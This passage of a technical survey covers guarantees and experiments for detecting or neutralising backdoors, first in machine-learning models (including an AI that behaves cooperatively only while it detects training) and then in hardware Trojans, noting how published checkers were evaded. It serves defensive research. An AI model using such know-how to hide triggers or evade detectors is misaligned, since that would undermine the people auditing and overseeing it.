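where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain of winning if ε is far below 1/VC. A smaller ε therefore helps this defender, although it hurts an auditor who has to search for the trigger. At run time the attacker delivers the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to find it. A small ε then only restricts how much the attacker can change.

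To test an input, the defender relearns the function repeatedly from fresh random samples. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, labeled with the suspect function's own answers. A sample this small has at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which f and f* disagree. A learning algorithm uses each sample to predict the answer for the input being tested, and the defender rejects that input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough samples the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

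The trigger must be random here too, because the guarantees of learning algorithms cover typical inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* freely might choose one that the algorithm tends to get wrong.

No method can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a set of equally likely inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker can therefore flip the answer on x* without changing the others, and the resulting function is still in the class and looks just as natural as the original.

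In the game, the defender gets the function's full description, but the voting method needs only random inputs and the function's outputs. An auditor with query access could therefore use the method if they can draw inputs from the right distribution. The limit on confidence also applies to defenders who read the description, so with unlimited computing power, seeing the weights can reduce the defender's chance of losing by at most a constant factor.

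Real defenders have limited computing power, and the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, and flagging is then efficient too for small enough ε. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits, even with access to the whole circuit. This class covers nearly anything a computer can calculate in reasonable time. The attacker can obfuscate the circuit, rewriting it so that its description reveals nothing useful. Neural networks can reproduce any such circuit, so the result also applies to the class of all neural networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction, but they consider obfuscation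 in a looser sense much more plausible.

Decision trees show what a defender can gain from the description when computing power is limited. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf after k tests with probability 2^-k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input follows a path of 30 or more tests is below one in a million. An attacker who wants to change the answer for x* and hardly any other input needs a long path that singles out x*. The defender can therefore reject any input whose path is suspiciously long. This takes about as long as running the tree once, but the defender has to see the tree. A defender with query access could relearn the tree from well-chosen queries, but would have to run it many more times.

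For a language model, the voting method would roughly mean training many new models on the suspect model's answers, which is hardly practical for a company that only wants to rent a model. The guarantee also assumes a random trigger, so it doesn't cover someone who searches for a phrase that suits their purpose. Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in the application that motivated their work, an AI system that behaves cooperatively only while it detects signs of being in training. Nothing makes the trigger random there either.

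### Correcting the answers without finding the backdoor

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no damage if there are none. As with redundancy proofs for untrusted chips, the aim is to get correct output rather than to determine whether the model or chip is compromised.

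The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on faulty programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the calculator compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least about 55% of the time. After many rounds with different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, though the user never finds out which sums the calculator gets wrong.

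A planter places errors deliberately, so a defence for models needs queries that the planter can't anticipate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues first consider a model that predicts a number from n input values. They assume that the true relationship is close to linear and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. To estimate the correct answer for an input x*, the defender randomly draws two points that lie on a straight line with x*. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, so the defender can use its answers at the two points to extrapolate to x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. A trigger at x* has no effect because the defender doesn't use the model's answer there.

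An alternative, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over small random changes to x*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a version of it in 2022. It protects the defender only if there is a known limit on how far the planter alters an input, and a planter can also corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighbourhood of x*. By contrast, the points on the line are mostly far from x*, so corrupting them all would ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

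The number of queries this method needs doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear relationship from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. The defender also needs no clean data. However, small errors grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the defender needs the model's error on most ordinary inputs to be below δ/(20n), which for 100 input values is 2,000 times smaller than δ. If the defender has some clean data and the noise in it is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth from order n to order n^0.9. It also prevents the planter from pushing the average answer for x* up or down.

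The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but errors can then grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where n is the number of input values. For n = 100 and d = 3, that is about 700 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

For some functions of n bits, the defender can replace the whole model. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of the bits in some group are set. The method covers functions whose weights are all either zero or reasonably large, again assuming that all inputs are equally likely. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the bits. The defender queries the model to learn which parities matter, then discards the model and estimates the weights of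 those parities from clean data. A planter can't hide an important parity without making the model less accurate than the method requires, so the new model is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

These guarantees hold even against backdoors that nobody can detect. The attacker may build the model in any way, as long as it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker may also choose x*. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the distribution of inputs and the trigger was drawn at random. Here the attacker has no control over the distribution or the true answers, which is more realistic for a company whose attacker can type any phrase but can't change which answers are correct.

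Whether a defender can succeed then depends on the structure of the task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a defender can learn nothing about x* from the model's answers to other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning up a model is then essentially no easier than learning the task from scratch. To use the calculator trick on a language model, a defender would have to turn a prompt into several random-looking prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann (2026) list whether natural language has this property "in any meaningful way" as an open question. *Backdoors in ML* is their set of notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the 2024 result.

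## Guarantees proved for testing untrusted chips

The calculator trick relies on the structure of addition. Chip testers can often rely on a golden reference instead. They can also make assumptions about what an attacker can build, or surround the suspect chip with a small trusted circuit. On this basis, researchers have proved that some tests catch every Trojan of a certain class, and that some designs keep Trojans from doing much harm. The proofs cover only digital Trojans, which communicate through the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs, so they don't apply to a Trojan that is triggered by a certain temperature or leaks a key by radio.

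### Covering every short trigger

A covering array of strength t is a suite of test vectors that contains every possible pattern on every set of t input bits, so it is certain to activate any trigger that reads at most t bits. A chip with 128 input bits has 8,128 pairs of bits, each with four possible patterns, which gives an attacker 32,512 possible two-bit triggers. The suite can be much smaller than that because each vector sets all 128 bits, and so sets every pair to one of its patterns at once. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, 2016) uses a suite of 11 vectors that contains all 32,512 patterns.

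They tried suites of strength two to eight on a simulated circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Most of their Trojans activated when eight of the 128 key bits matched a chosen pattern. The Trojan then flipped the signal that selects encryption or decryption, so the output was wrong. The strength-eight suite covers all 366 trillion possible triggers of this kind with 17,544 vectors. The tester compares each output with that of a trusted software version of AES.

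Voyiatzis and colleagues built 112 variants of the eight-bit Trojan and list results for 17 of them. The strength-eight suite activated each of the 17 between 43 and 272 times. The strength-six and strength-seven suites, with only 720 and 2,462 vectors, are not guaranteed to activate eight-bit triggers, but they also activated all 17 at least once.

Random vectors did about as well as the suite. In a comparison on four of the Trojans, 17,544 random vectors activated each one 62 to 82 times, while the suite activated each one 43 to 142 times. A given eight-bit pattern appears on average in one of every 256 random vectors, so the expected number of random activations was about 69 per Trojan.

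Voyiatzis and colleagues still recommend covering arrays, because random vectors can leave gaps. When they counted the six-bit patterns in 720 random vectors, about 4.3 million out of 347 billion were missing. They lacked the computing capacity to repeat the count for longer patterns, but the sampling formula gives an upper limit on the chance that any pattern is missing. This limit is the chance of missing one t-bit pattern, calculated with ε = 2^-t, multiplied by the number of patterns.

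| Bits the trigger reads | Possible triggers | Vectors in the suite | Random vectors that give a 99% chance of covering all triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 53 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 366 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 1,980 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | 9,745 |

For the shorter triggers, the suites need many fewer tests than the random sets. At eight bits, the suite is larger than the random set, and its only advantage is certainty.

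A more serious limitation is that an eight-bit trigger isn't very rare. It activates on one random input in 256, so 766 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting any particular one. Longer triggers are rarer, but they need larger suites. Each vector contains only one of the 2^t possible patterns for a given group of t bits, so a suite of strength t has at least 2^t vectors. If all inputs are equally likely, a trigger that reads t bits has a rarity ε of 2^-t, so the suite needs at least 1/ε vectors, compared with about 3/ε random tests for a 95% chance of a hit. Covering arrays therefore still need a very large number of tests to find very rare triggers. A 30-bit trigger would take more than a billion vectors, and the 128-bit cheat code that Waksman and Sethumadhavan described would take at least 2^128.

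The guarantee therefore helps only if attackers keep their triggers short. Voyiatzis and colleagues argue that attackers have a reason to do so, because a trigger that reads more bits needs more gates, and beyond some size the usual design tools would easily reveal the extra logic. The researchers don't settle whether eight bits is enough, and they leave Trojans with memory, such as those that wait for a sequence of inputs, to future work.

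### Tampering that adds no gates

A much smaller test set is enough if the attacker is more strictly limited. Gałązka (2024), in *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans*, considers an attacker who can tamper with any number of wires in a circuit but can't add gates or change the layout. The attacker can make each wire stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or carry the opposite of the correct value.

The designer converts the circuit into an equivalent one that is easier to test, with a few extra inputs and several dozen extra outputs. The new circuit is at most 12 times as large as the original, and it comes with fewer than 150 test inputs. If the manufactured chip gives the right output for all of these, it will give the right output for every input, however long it is in use.

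The tests have to make every wire carry both 0 and 1, because if a wire should carry 0 in every test, the tests can't detect that it is stuck at 0. Finding such inputs for an arbitrary circuit is computationally hard, and for some circuits none exist, so the designer converts the circuit into one for which a small set of such inputs is known.

This result has no term for trigger rarity because the attacker has so little freedom. The attacker can't add gates that detect a trigger, as the usual kind of Trojan does. The proof also requires a circuit without memory, which can't contain a time bomb, and assumes that when a gate's output feeds several other gates, tampering affects all of them in the same way.

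### Comparing copies of the chip

A manufacturer with full control can replace the whole chip. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, against such a manufacturer, testing a single chip in advance with at most T queries gives no useful protection, because a time bomb can stay inactive until the tests are over.

A chip without memory has to treat an input the same way in testing and in use. So if it answers all T random tests correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it answers at most about 3/T of inputs incorrectly.

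Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a similar bound for Trojans with memory. In their scheme, the buyer orders several copies of the chip, all of which the manufacturer may have tampered with, and connects them to a simple master circuit from a trusted source. The master circuit passes inputs to the copies, compares their outputs and stops with a warning if they disagree.

Two copies of the chip are enough to defend against time bombs. The tester runs the first copy on a random number of inputs, anywhere from zero to T − 1, and checks the answers, but leaves the second copy untested. In use, the master sends every input to both. If the manufacturer set both copies to misbehave after the same number of queries, they will start misbehaving at different times, and the master will see them disagree. The manufacturer can't correct for the difference without knowing how many tests the first copy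 received.

Cheat codes defeat this version because both copies receive the same inputs. A rare input can switch both to wrong answers at the same moment, and because their outputs continue to match, the master does not detect the error.

The full scheme uses twelve copies. The master always sends the real input to the first copy, and tosses a coin to decide whether the second or the third also receives it. Suppose a trigger reaches the first and second copies and makes both misbehave from then on. The coin will soon select the third copy, which has probably not seen a trigger. Its correct answer will differ from the first copy's, and the master will stop. The other copies provide further cross-checks, partly on random inputs generated by the master.

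For any probability c > 0, there is a constant c′ such that, for large enough T and a long enough period of use, any manufacturer has a chance of less than c of escaping detection while at least c′/T of the answers are wrong. The scheme therefore catches Trojans that are wrong on significantly more than 1/T of inputs.

The constant c′ can be large. In the proof for two copies against Trojans that can only count queries, c′ is about 378,000 when c is 5%. With a billion tests, the bound would then be roughly one wrong answer in 2,600. Chakraborty and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these numbers.

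They also prove that no scheme of this kind can improve on 1/T by more than a constant factor. The manufacturer could make all the copies wrong in the same way on the same small, random set of inputs. Only tests against the golden reference could then catch the errors, because the copies would still agree with each other. With twelve copies and a T of one million, the tester can send at most 12 million queries. If the set makes up one in 12 million of all inputs, there is about a 37% chance that every query misses it. This is the same sampling bound as before, and it holds however complex the master is.

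The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, an honestly made version of the chip must have no changing memory, so that the right answer depends only on the current input. Second, the inputs must be independent random draws. If some rare inputs tended to arrive in quick succession, for example, several copies might receive a trigger before the master had made a revealing comparison. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can choose the inputs.

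Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that encryption is also a poor fit. If an attacker can read the outputs, wrong answers could leak the key bit by bit, even if only about 1/T of the answers are wrong. They suggest combining the outputs of several protected ciphers so the key stays hidden unless all of them fail at once, but they have not proved that this works.

The scheme needs no change to the chip's design, so buyers could use it with existing chips. But paying for twelve chips to do the work of one is hardly practical, as the paper acknowledges. The paper conjectures that two copies would be enough. The master would normally send each input to one copy chosen at random, but occasionally send it to both and compare their outputs. In the version the paper highlights, with T set to one million, the master would compare the copies on about one input in a thousand.

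### Splitting the inputs and varying the tests

Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016), in *Private Circuits III*, proposed testing amplification, a method that works even when the attacker chooses the inputs. It also needs a trusted master circuit, but its untrusted chips have a different design. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, built a prototype and estimated the cost of a complete system.

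The master combines each input with random bits and splits the result into shares for three chips. Each share on its own looks random, whatever the input. The chips then compute the answer together using a cryptographic technique called multiparty computation, passing messages to each other through the master. Finally, the master combines their shares into the output.

Because the input is split, no chip receives the actual input, so an attacker can't get a cheat code to a Trojan. Splitting also makes test inputs and real inputs look equally random to the chips, so they can't detect a test.

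A Trojan can still act as a time bomb by counting inputs and activating after a set number. To defend against this, the tester runs a random number of tests, between 1 and t, on each group of three chips, and then uses the group for only n real inputs, where n is much smaller than t. To succeed, the time bomb must go off during those n uses. The manufacturer doesn't know when they will begin, so the chance of this is at most n/t. For a thousand uses and up to a million tests, that bound is one in a thousand.

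To reduce the risk further, the master runs λ groups in parallel, each with its own random number of tests, and takes a majority vote. A wrong output now requires at least half of the groups to fail within their n uses. The probability of this is at most

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half of λ, rounded up. The factor 4 allows for the different sets of groups that could fail. With n/t at one in a thousand, five groups bring the probability down to about 6 in 100 million. None of the groups has to be honest. All the untrusted chips can come from a single malicious manufacturer, because the protection comes from the random test counts, which the manufacturer can't predict.

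Bronchain and colleagues built one group on a circuit board with four programmable chips, one of which was the master. The parts cost 120 dollars, and the board encrypted up to about 2.4 megabits a second with AES. They used this prototype to calculate figures for a system with 13 groups, assuming faster connections between the chips. After seven days of testing, that system could encrypt one gigabit with a probability of wrong output of at most 2^-89. They estimated its total cost at 640 dollars.

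That is a lot of testing for a short period of use, since one gigabit takes about half a minute to encrypt at the projected speeds. Encrypting less data requires fewer groups. For 1,000 bits, five groups and one day of testing would keep the probability below 2^-90.

The proof does not cover a Trojan in the master, so the buyer has to build that part honestly or inspect it by other means. Bronchain and colleagues therefore tried to make it as small as possible. For the system with 13 groups, the master would need the equivalent of 337 simple logic gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit. They expect the comparison to be more favourable for larger systems, because one master could serve several encryption functions. They leave open how easily someone could hide a Trojan in such a small circuit.

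If a manufacturer can replace whole chips, no protection is possible unless at least one part is trusted. Gałązka cites a proof of this by Dziembowski and colleagues, which also shows that the trusted part must do some non-trivial computation of its own.

Buyers can also protect themselves by using several manufacturers. *Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal model for judging the security of chips made by outside factories. Bronchain and colleagues discuss a 2017 system by Mavroudis and colleagues that fails only if the parts from all k independent factories contain backdoors. If each factory had a 10% chance of supplying a backdoored part, using three factories would reduce the risk to one in a thousand. But there is no accepted way to estimate that chance, and it is difficult to find many factories that are really independent.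 Testing amplification replaces the estimate with n/t, which the tester controls.

### Checking a proof with every answer

Verifiable computation needs no testing beforehand. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a buyer whose only available trusted chips may be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive than the best untrusted ones. (An ASIC is a chip made for one particular purpose.) The buyer has the fast, untrusted chip compute the answer and a proof that it is right. A trusted chip checks the proof and passes on the answer only if the proof is valid.

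The guarantee holds however rare the trigger is, and whether it depends on an input, a count or both, because a Trojan can produce a wrong answer but has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of it. The guarantee also holds for any number of uses and for inputs that an attacker has chosen. The checker doesn't need a golden reference, because it never computes the correct answer itself.

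With verifiable computation, a Trojan can still stop the system from working by sending invalid proofs, perhaps from the first query. Bronchain and colleagues point out that testing amplification prevents this, because the majority vote still gives correct answers when a few groups fail. They also note that verifiable computation needs a more complex trusted circuit.

The method is worthwhile only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than running the whole computation on the trusted chip. *Verifiable ASICs* presents a design called Zebra that meets this condition for "a class of real computations". However, Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) noted in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* that this comparison left out precomputation, the work required before the system can start.

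| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array of strength eight (Voyiatzis and colleagues) | The tests activate every trigger that reads up to eight of 128 input bits | Trojan without memory; payload changes the output; golden reference | 17,544 tests |
| Easily testable circuit (Gałązka) | A chip that passes is right on every input | Chip without memory; attacker tampers with wires but adds no gates | Circuit up to 12 times as large; fewer than 150 tests |
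| Twelve copies (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Trojans wrong on significantly more than 1/T of inputs are caught with high probability | Task without memory; independent random inputs; trusted master; golden reference for the tests | Twelve chips; fewer than T tests on each of six |
| Testing amplification (Dziembowski and colleagues) | The next n answers are all right, except with probability (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉ | Trusted master; correct outputs known for the tests; n much smaller than t | New design; 3λ chips; up to t tests on each |
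| Verifiable computation (Wahby and colleagues) | Every answer that passes the check is right, except with negligible probability | Trusted checker; secure proof system | A proof for every answer; a Trojan can stop the service |

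## Chip experiments on trigger rarity and on detectors that were evaded

Covering arrays are practical only if the trigger reads a few of the chip's input bits. Most chip experiments instead involve triggers that read signals inside the circuit, which are the 0s and 1s on its wires. Some signals hardly ever take one of the two values, and an attacker can combine several of these rare values into a very rare trigger with a handful of extra gates. In response, some researchers generate tests that make many rare values appear together. Others inspect the design for logic that hardly ever does anything.

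### Triggers built from rare signals

Researchers call a signal rare if one of its values has a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1. Rare signals arise in ordinary circuits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If each input is 1 half the time, independently of the other, the output is 1 a quarter of the time. If a second AND gate combines that output with one more such input, its output is 1 an eighth of the time.

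Suppose a trigger fires when q signals take their rare values at once, with probabilities p₁ to p_q. If the signals are independent, the trigger's rarity ε is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each rare value has probability 0.1. A trigger that reads four such signals fires on one random input in 10,000, and a trigger that reads twelve fires on one in a trillion. By the sampling bound, a 95% chance of hitting the trigger takes about 30,000 random tests with four signals and three trillion with twelve.

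The product rule assumes independence, but signals in the same circuit often depend on the same inputs. If two signals with probability 0.1 always take their rare values together, the joint probability is 0.1, not 0.01. If they never do, the trigger can't fire. In *Automated Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique Sampling* (2020), Lyu and Mishra built 1,000 triggers in a public test circuit called s35932, each from eight signals whose rare values had probability 0.1 or less. If the signals had been independent, 100,000 random tests should have activated at most about one of the triggers, but the tests activated all 1,000.

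### MERO: setting each rare signal many times

*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test generator for designers who have sent a circuit to an untrusted foundry. Later researchers still use it as a baseline.

1. Simulate the clean design on 100,000 random tests and list every signal that takes one of its values at most 20% of the time.
2. Rank the random tests by how many rare values each produces.
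3. Take the tests in that order, flip their bits one at a time, and keep a flip if it produces more rare values.
4. Add the modified test to the final set if it helps a signal that has not yet taken its rare value N times.
5. Stop when every rare signal has reached N.

The designer doesn't know which signals the trigger reads, but hopes that if every candidate signal takes its rare value often enough, the trigger's signals will sometimes do so together. Each time the first trigger signal takes its rare value, the others have some chance of doing the same. If the signals are independent, the expected number of activations is therefore roughly N × p₂ × … × p_q. For four signals with probability 0.1 and an N of 1,000, that is one activation. The real number should be higher, because the formula treats the tests as random, while the bit flips favour tests with many rare values at once.

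Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimated coverage from a sample, because even a circuit of 451 gates has about 10^11 possible Trojans with up to four trigger signals. They drew 100,000 Trojans for each circuit (10,000 for the three circuits with memory), each with two or four randomly chosen rare signals and a random place for the payload. They discarded triggers that no input could activate. They then counted how many Trojans the tests activated and how many the tests detected because a wrong value reached an output. The averages below are for eight circuits from ISCAS-85 and ISCAS-89, two public collections from the 1980s, with N set to 1,000.

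| | Standard manufacturing tests | 100,000 random tests | MERO (14,534 tests on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signal triggers, activated | 74.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Two-signal triggers, detected | 58.1% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Four-signal triggers, activated | 19.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| Four-signal triggers, detected | 13.4% | 72.3% | 82.8% |

MERO's main advantage over random testing was that it needed about 85% fewer tests. In one circuit, it detected 90% of four-signal Trojans, compared with 30% for random testing. In three others, random testing detected more than MERO but used about 7 to 20 times as many tests.

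The researchers also tested triggers that count how often a rare condition occurs. For counters with 32 states, MERO detected 87.7% of the Trojans and random testing detected 78.2%. These counters are very small compared with the 40-bit time bomb that Waksman and Sethumadhavan described, which has about a trillion states.

The tester needs the intended design to find the rare signals and, later, to know the correct outputs. For circuits with memory, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues also assume full scan, which is extra test wiring that lets the tester set and read the chip's stored bits directly. Someone with only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs could not find the rare signals.

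### Larger circuits and rarer triggers

The formula for expected activations also shows a weakness of MERO. For a trigger with eight signals, each with probability 0.1, an N of 1,000 gives only 0.0001 expected activations, and N would have to be ten million to give one. According to *AdaTest* (2022), which presents another test generator, MERO explores only a small part of the space of possible tests. An intermediate method that combined a genetic algorithm with a logic solver had better coverage, but was slow and needed a lot of memory.

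Lyu and Mishra work backwards from the rare values to the inputs. Their program picks a rare signal at random and then tries to add others, using a solver to check each time whether some input would produce all the chosen rare values at once. When the program can't add any more signals, the solver supplies such an input, which becomes a test. They call the set of signals a maximal satisfiable clique, because in a graph that links compatible signals, every signal in the set is linked to every other. A test that produces 50 rare values at once activates all of the roughly 537 million triggers that can be made from eight of those signals.

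They compared the methods on seven ISCAS circuits and two larger designs, a memory controller and a MIPS processor, with 1,000 eight-signal triggers for each. For the two larger designs, they used only signals that take their rare value with probability 0.005 or less. If the signals are independent, such a trigger fires on fewer than one random input in 10^18. On the MIPS processor, clique sampling activated 95.6% of the triggers with 25,042 tests. The same number of MERO tests activated 0.2%, and a million random tests activated none. Average coverage across all nine designs was 93.1% for clique sampling, 30.7% for MERO and 13.4% for random testing. So someone who can calculate backwards through the design can easily activate a trigger that random inputs would almost never activate.

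Gohil and colleagues replaced the random choice of signals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program's reward grew with the number of compatible rare signals it combined. On four small circuits with four-signal triggers, the resulting tests activated 95.75% of the triggers, compared with 83.5% for clique sampling and 86.5% for an earlier reinforcement learning method called TGRL. On one of these circuits, the share of triggers activated hardly fell when they increased the number of signals per trigger to twelve.

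They also report needing 169 times fewer tests on average than the two older methods. Two circuits account for nearly all of that, because one needed only six tests and the other eight. For the other five circuits in the average, the reduction was between 1 and 5 times. The sample was also small, at 100 Trojans per circuit. On MIPS, their method activated 97 of them with 1,304 tests, while clique sampling activated all 100 with 25,000. In a sample that size, a result of 97% could mean true coverage of about 92% to 99%.

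Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* (2023), present a method that uses software chip companies already have for finding manufacturing defects. To test for stuck wires, this software finds inputs that set a chosen wire to 0 or 1, so it can also find inputs that produce rare values. On seven ISCAS circuits, with triggers of one to six signals and a threshold of 0.2, one version of the method detected all of the sampled Trojans. On larger designs it did worse, even though the triggers used only the 130 rarest signals:

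| Design | Signals | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption circuit | 90,956 | 91.2% |
| Digital signature circuit | 107,925 | 82.3% |
| Processor core RISCY | 352,968 | 59.1% |
| Processor core RISCV-UE | 497,843 | 54.8% |

Generating the tests took more than five days for each of the two processor cores. Clique sampling could not process any of the four designs. The search can therefore be hard at some scales even when the design is known.

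In another experiment, Jayasena and Mishra measured how much scan wiring helps, using ten AES circuits with Trojans whose triggers sit in rarely used branches of the design. Without scan, a second version of their method reached between 20% and 100% of the rare branches after 4 to 17 hours. With scan, it reached all of them in every circuit within 11 seconds. MERO reached none of them in eight of the ten circuits.

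Coverage figures from different papers are hard to compare. On the ISCAS circuit c5315, Lyu and Mishra reported that clique sampling activated 98.8% of eight-signal triggers. Gohil and colleagues measured 61% for the same method on four-signal triggers, which should be easier to activate. On another circuit, c2670, Jayasena and Mishra reported 27.6% coverage for MERO, whose developers had reported at least 90% with the same threshold and N. The researchers drew their triggers in different ways and may have implemented the methods differently. Comparisons within one paper are more informative, but the people who ran the older methods were usually promoting a new one.

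All of these methods need the chip's design. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it for off-the-shelf processors. The buyer of such a processor has no list of its gates but knows its instruction set, the commands it accepts. Hasan and colleagues identified rare internal events in an open-source processor, such as an attempt to read from a misaligned memory address. They had a language model write programs that caused these events, then ran the programs on two other processors whose designs they treated as unknown.

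On a processor with the same instruction set, the programs caused 253 of the 304 events with a rarity of 5% or less. On a simpler processor with a similar instruction set, they caused 86 of 101. For sequences of several events, some with a joint probability below 10^-15, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

This experiment comes closer to query access than the others, but the researchers measured only activation. Both target processors were open-source, so they could look inside to see whether an event had occurred. A real buyer would have to notice a payload from the outside. Hasan and colleagues expect coverage to fall if the purchased processor has features that the open design lacks, such as memory protection.

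### Designing circuits with fewer rare signals

A designer can also leave an attacker fewer rare signals to use. Jayasena and Mishra, in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, found that smaller circuits tend to have fewer of them. In one example, simplifying a small circuit without changing its function raised the probability of its rarest value from 0.22 to 0.25.

They then used standard design software to produce larger and smaller versions of five real designs of 10,000 to 300,000 gates. The smallest versions took up 5% to 12% less area than the largest and had 3% to 12% fewer signals with a rarity below 0.1. Generating tests became 6% to 14% faster with MERO and 18% to 28% faster with clique sampling. They compared coverage only on the signature circuit, where both methods detected more Trojans in the smaller version.

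The choice of components also affects detection. Jayasena and Mishra built two arithmetic units that did the same calculations but used different adders, and the same test generators detected far more Trojans in one than in the other.

These measures have little downside, since designers usually want small circuits anyway. An earlier approach, which reduced rarity by making the circuit depend on a secret key, increased the area by 32%. But the benefit is also modest. If a designer removes 12% of the rare signals, about 60% of the possible four-signal triggers remain, because 0.88^4 is about 0.6. On a large chip, an attacker would still have many millions to choose from.

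### Checkers that looked for unused logic

A trusted design doesn't help a company that buys ready-made circuit blocks and suspects the blocks themselves. For this case, several groups developed checkers that read the suspect design and flag logic that is almost always idle, assuming that a trigger has to be rare. Behnam (2018) compares three of them in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*.

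Unused Circuit Identification (UCI) used the tests that designers already run to verify a design. If two connected signals were equal throughout those tests, the logic between them had made no difference, so UCI marked it as suspicious. BlueChip, the system that included UCI, then replaced that logic.

VeriTrust, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues presented in 2013, also starts from the verification tests. It treats the output as irrelevant for every combination of inputs that the tests did not cover, and then simplifies the logic. Inputs that become unnecessary may belong to a trigger, since a trigger that never fired had no effect on the tested cases. According to Behnam, its main advantage was that it worked regardless of how the attacker had implemented the Trojan.

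The third checker, FANCI, needs no verification tests. It estimates how often each input to a piece of logic affects the result, and flags inputs whose influence falls below a threshold. For example, an input that matters only when 20 other bits match a certain pattern affects the result in about one case in a million. FANCI was supposed to miss no Trojans because its results did not depend on how thorough the tests were.

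All three claims proved too strong. Later researchers published Trojans that UCI does not detect. Another paper, *DeTrust*, presented Trojans that VeriTrust and FANCI both miss.

The checkers also raise false alarms. UCI and VeriTrust flag harmless logic if the verification tests don't exercise it. FANCI misses parts of Trojans if its threshold is low and flags many harmless gates if it is high. Behnam points out another weakness of FANCI, that an attacker can run it too because it needs only the design.

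FANCI's developers responded by testing it against people as well as benchmarks. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes an exercise in which one team built malicious circuits and the other tried to find them. This tests a checker better than a fixed set of circuits does, because the attackers can adapt to the method.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) presents a method that does not rely on triggers being rare. It uses mathematical proof to guarantee detection however long or complex the trigger sequence is, and it needs no golden reference. The guarantee covers only specialised circuits in which earlier tasks do not affect the result of the current one.

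Jayasena and Mishra discuss a Trojan whose trigger does not use rare signals. They say the tester can add other suspicious signals to the list of targets without changing the test generator. This helps only if the tester already suspects the right signals and the chip's inputs can control them. They concede that otherwise their method does about as well as random testing.

Some new checkers still treat unusual structure as a sign of a Trojan. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) learns which patterns of connections are normal in a design and ranks gates by how much they deviate, so that an inspector can examine the most unusual ones first. The paper acknowledges that a Trojan whose structure exactly matches its surroundings could blend in, but calls this "practically prohibitive" in a dense chip. Earlier checkers relied on similar judgements about what attackers could manage, so this one needs to be tested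 by people trying to evade it.

### Sampled Trojans and small benchmarks

The coverage figures for test generators all come from sample Trojans that the researchers assembled at random from rare signals, which are what the generators target. A coverage of 95% means that the tests activate 95% of such triggers, not that they have a 95% chance of catching a real attacker. An attacker may choose signals for other reasons or deliberately pick combinations that the published methods miss. Many of the circuits are also tiny by modern standards, with a few thousand gates.

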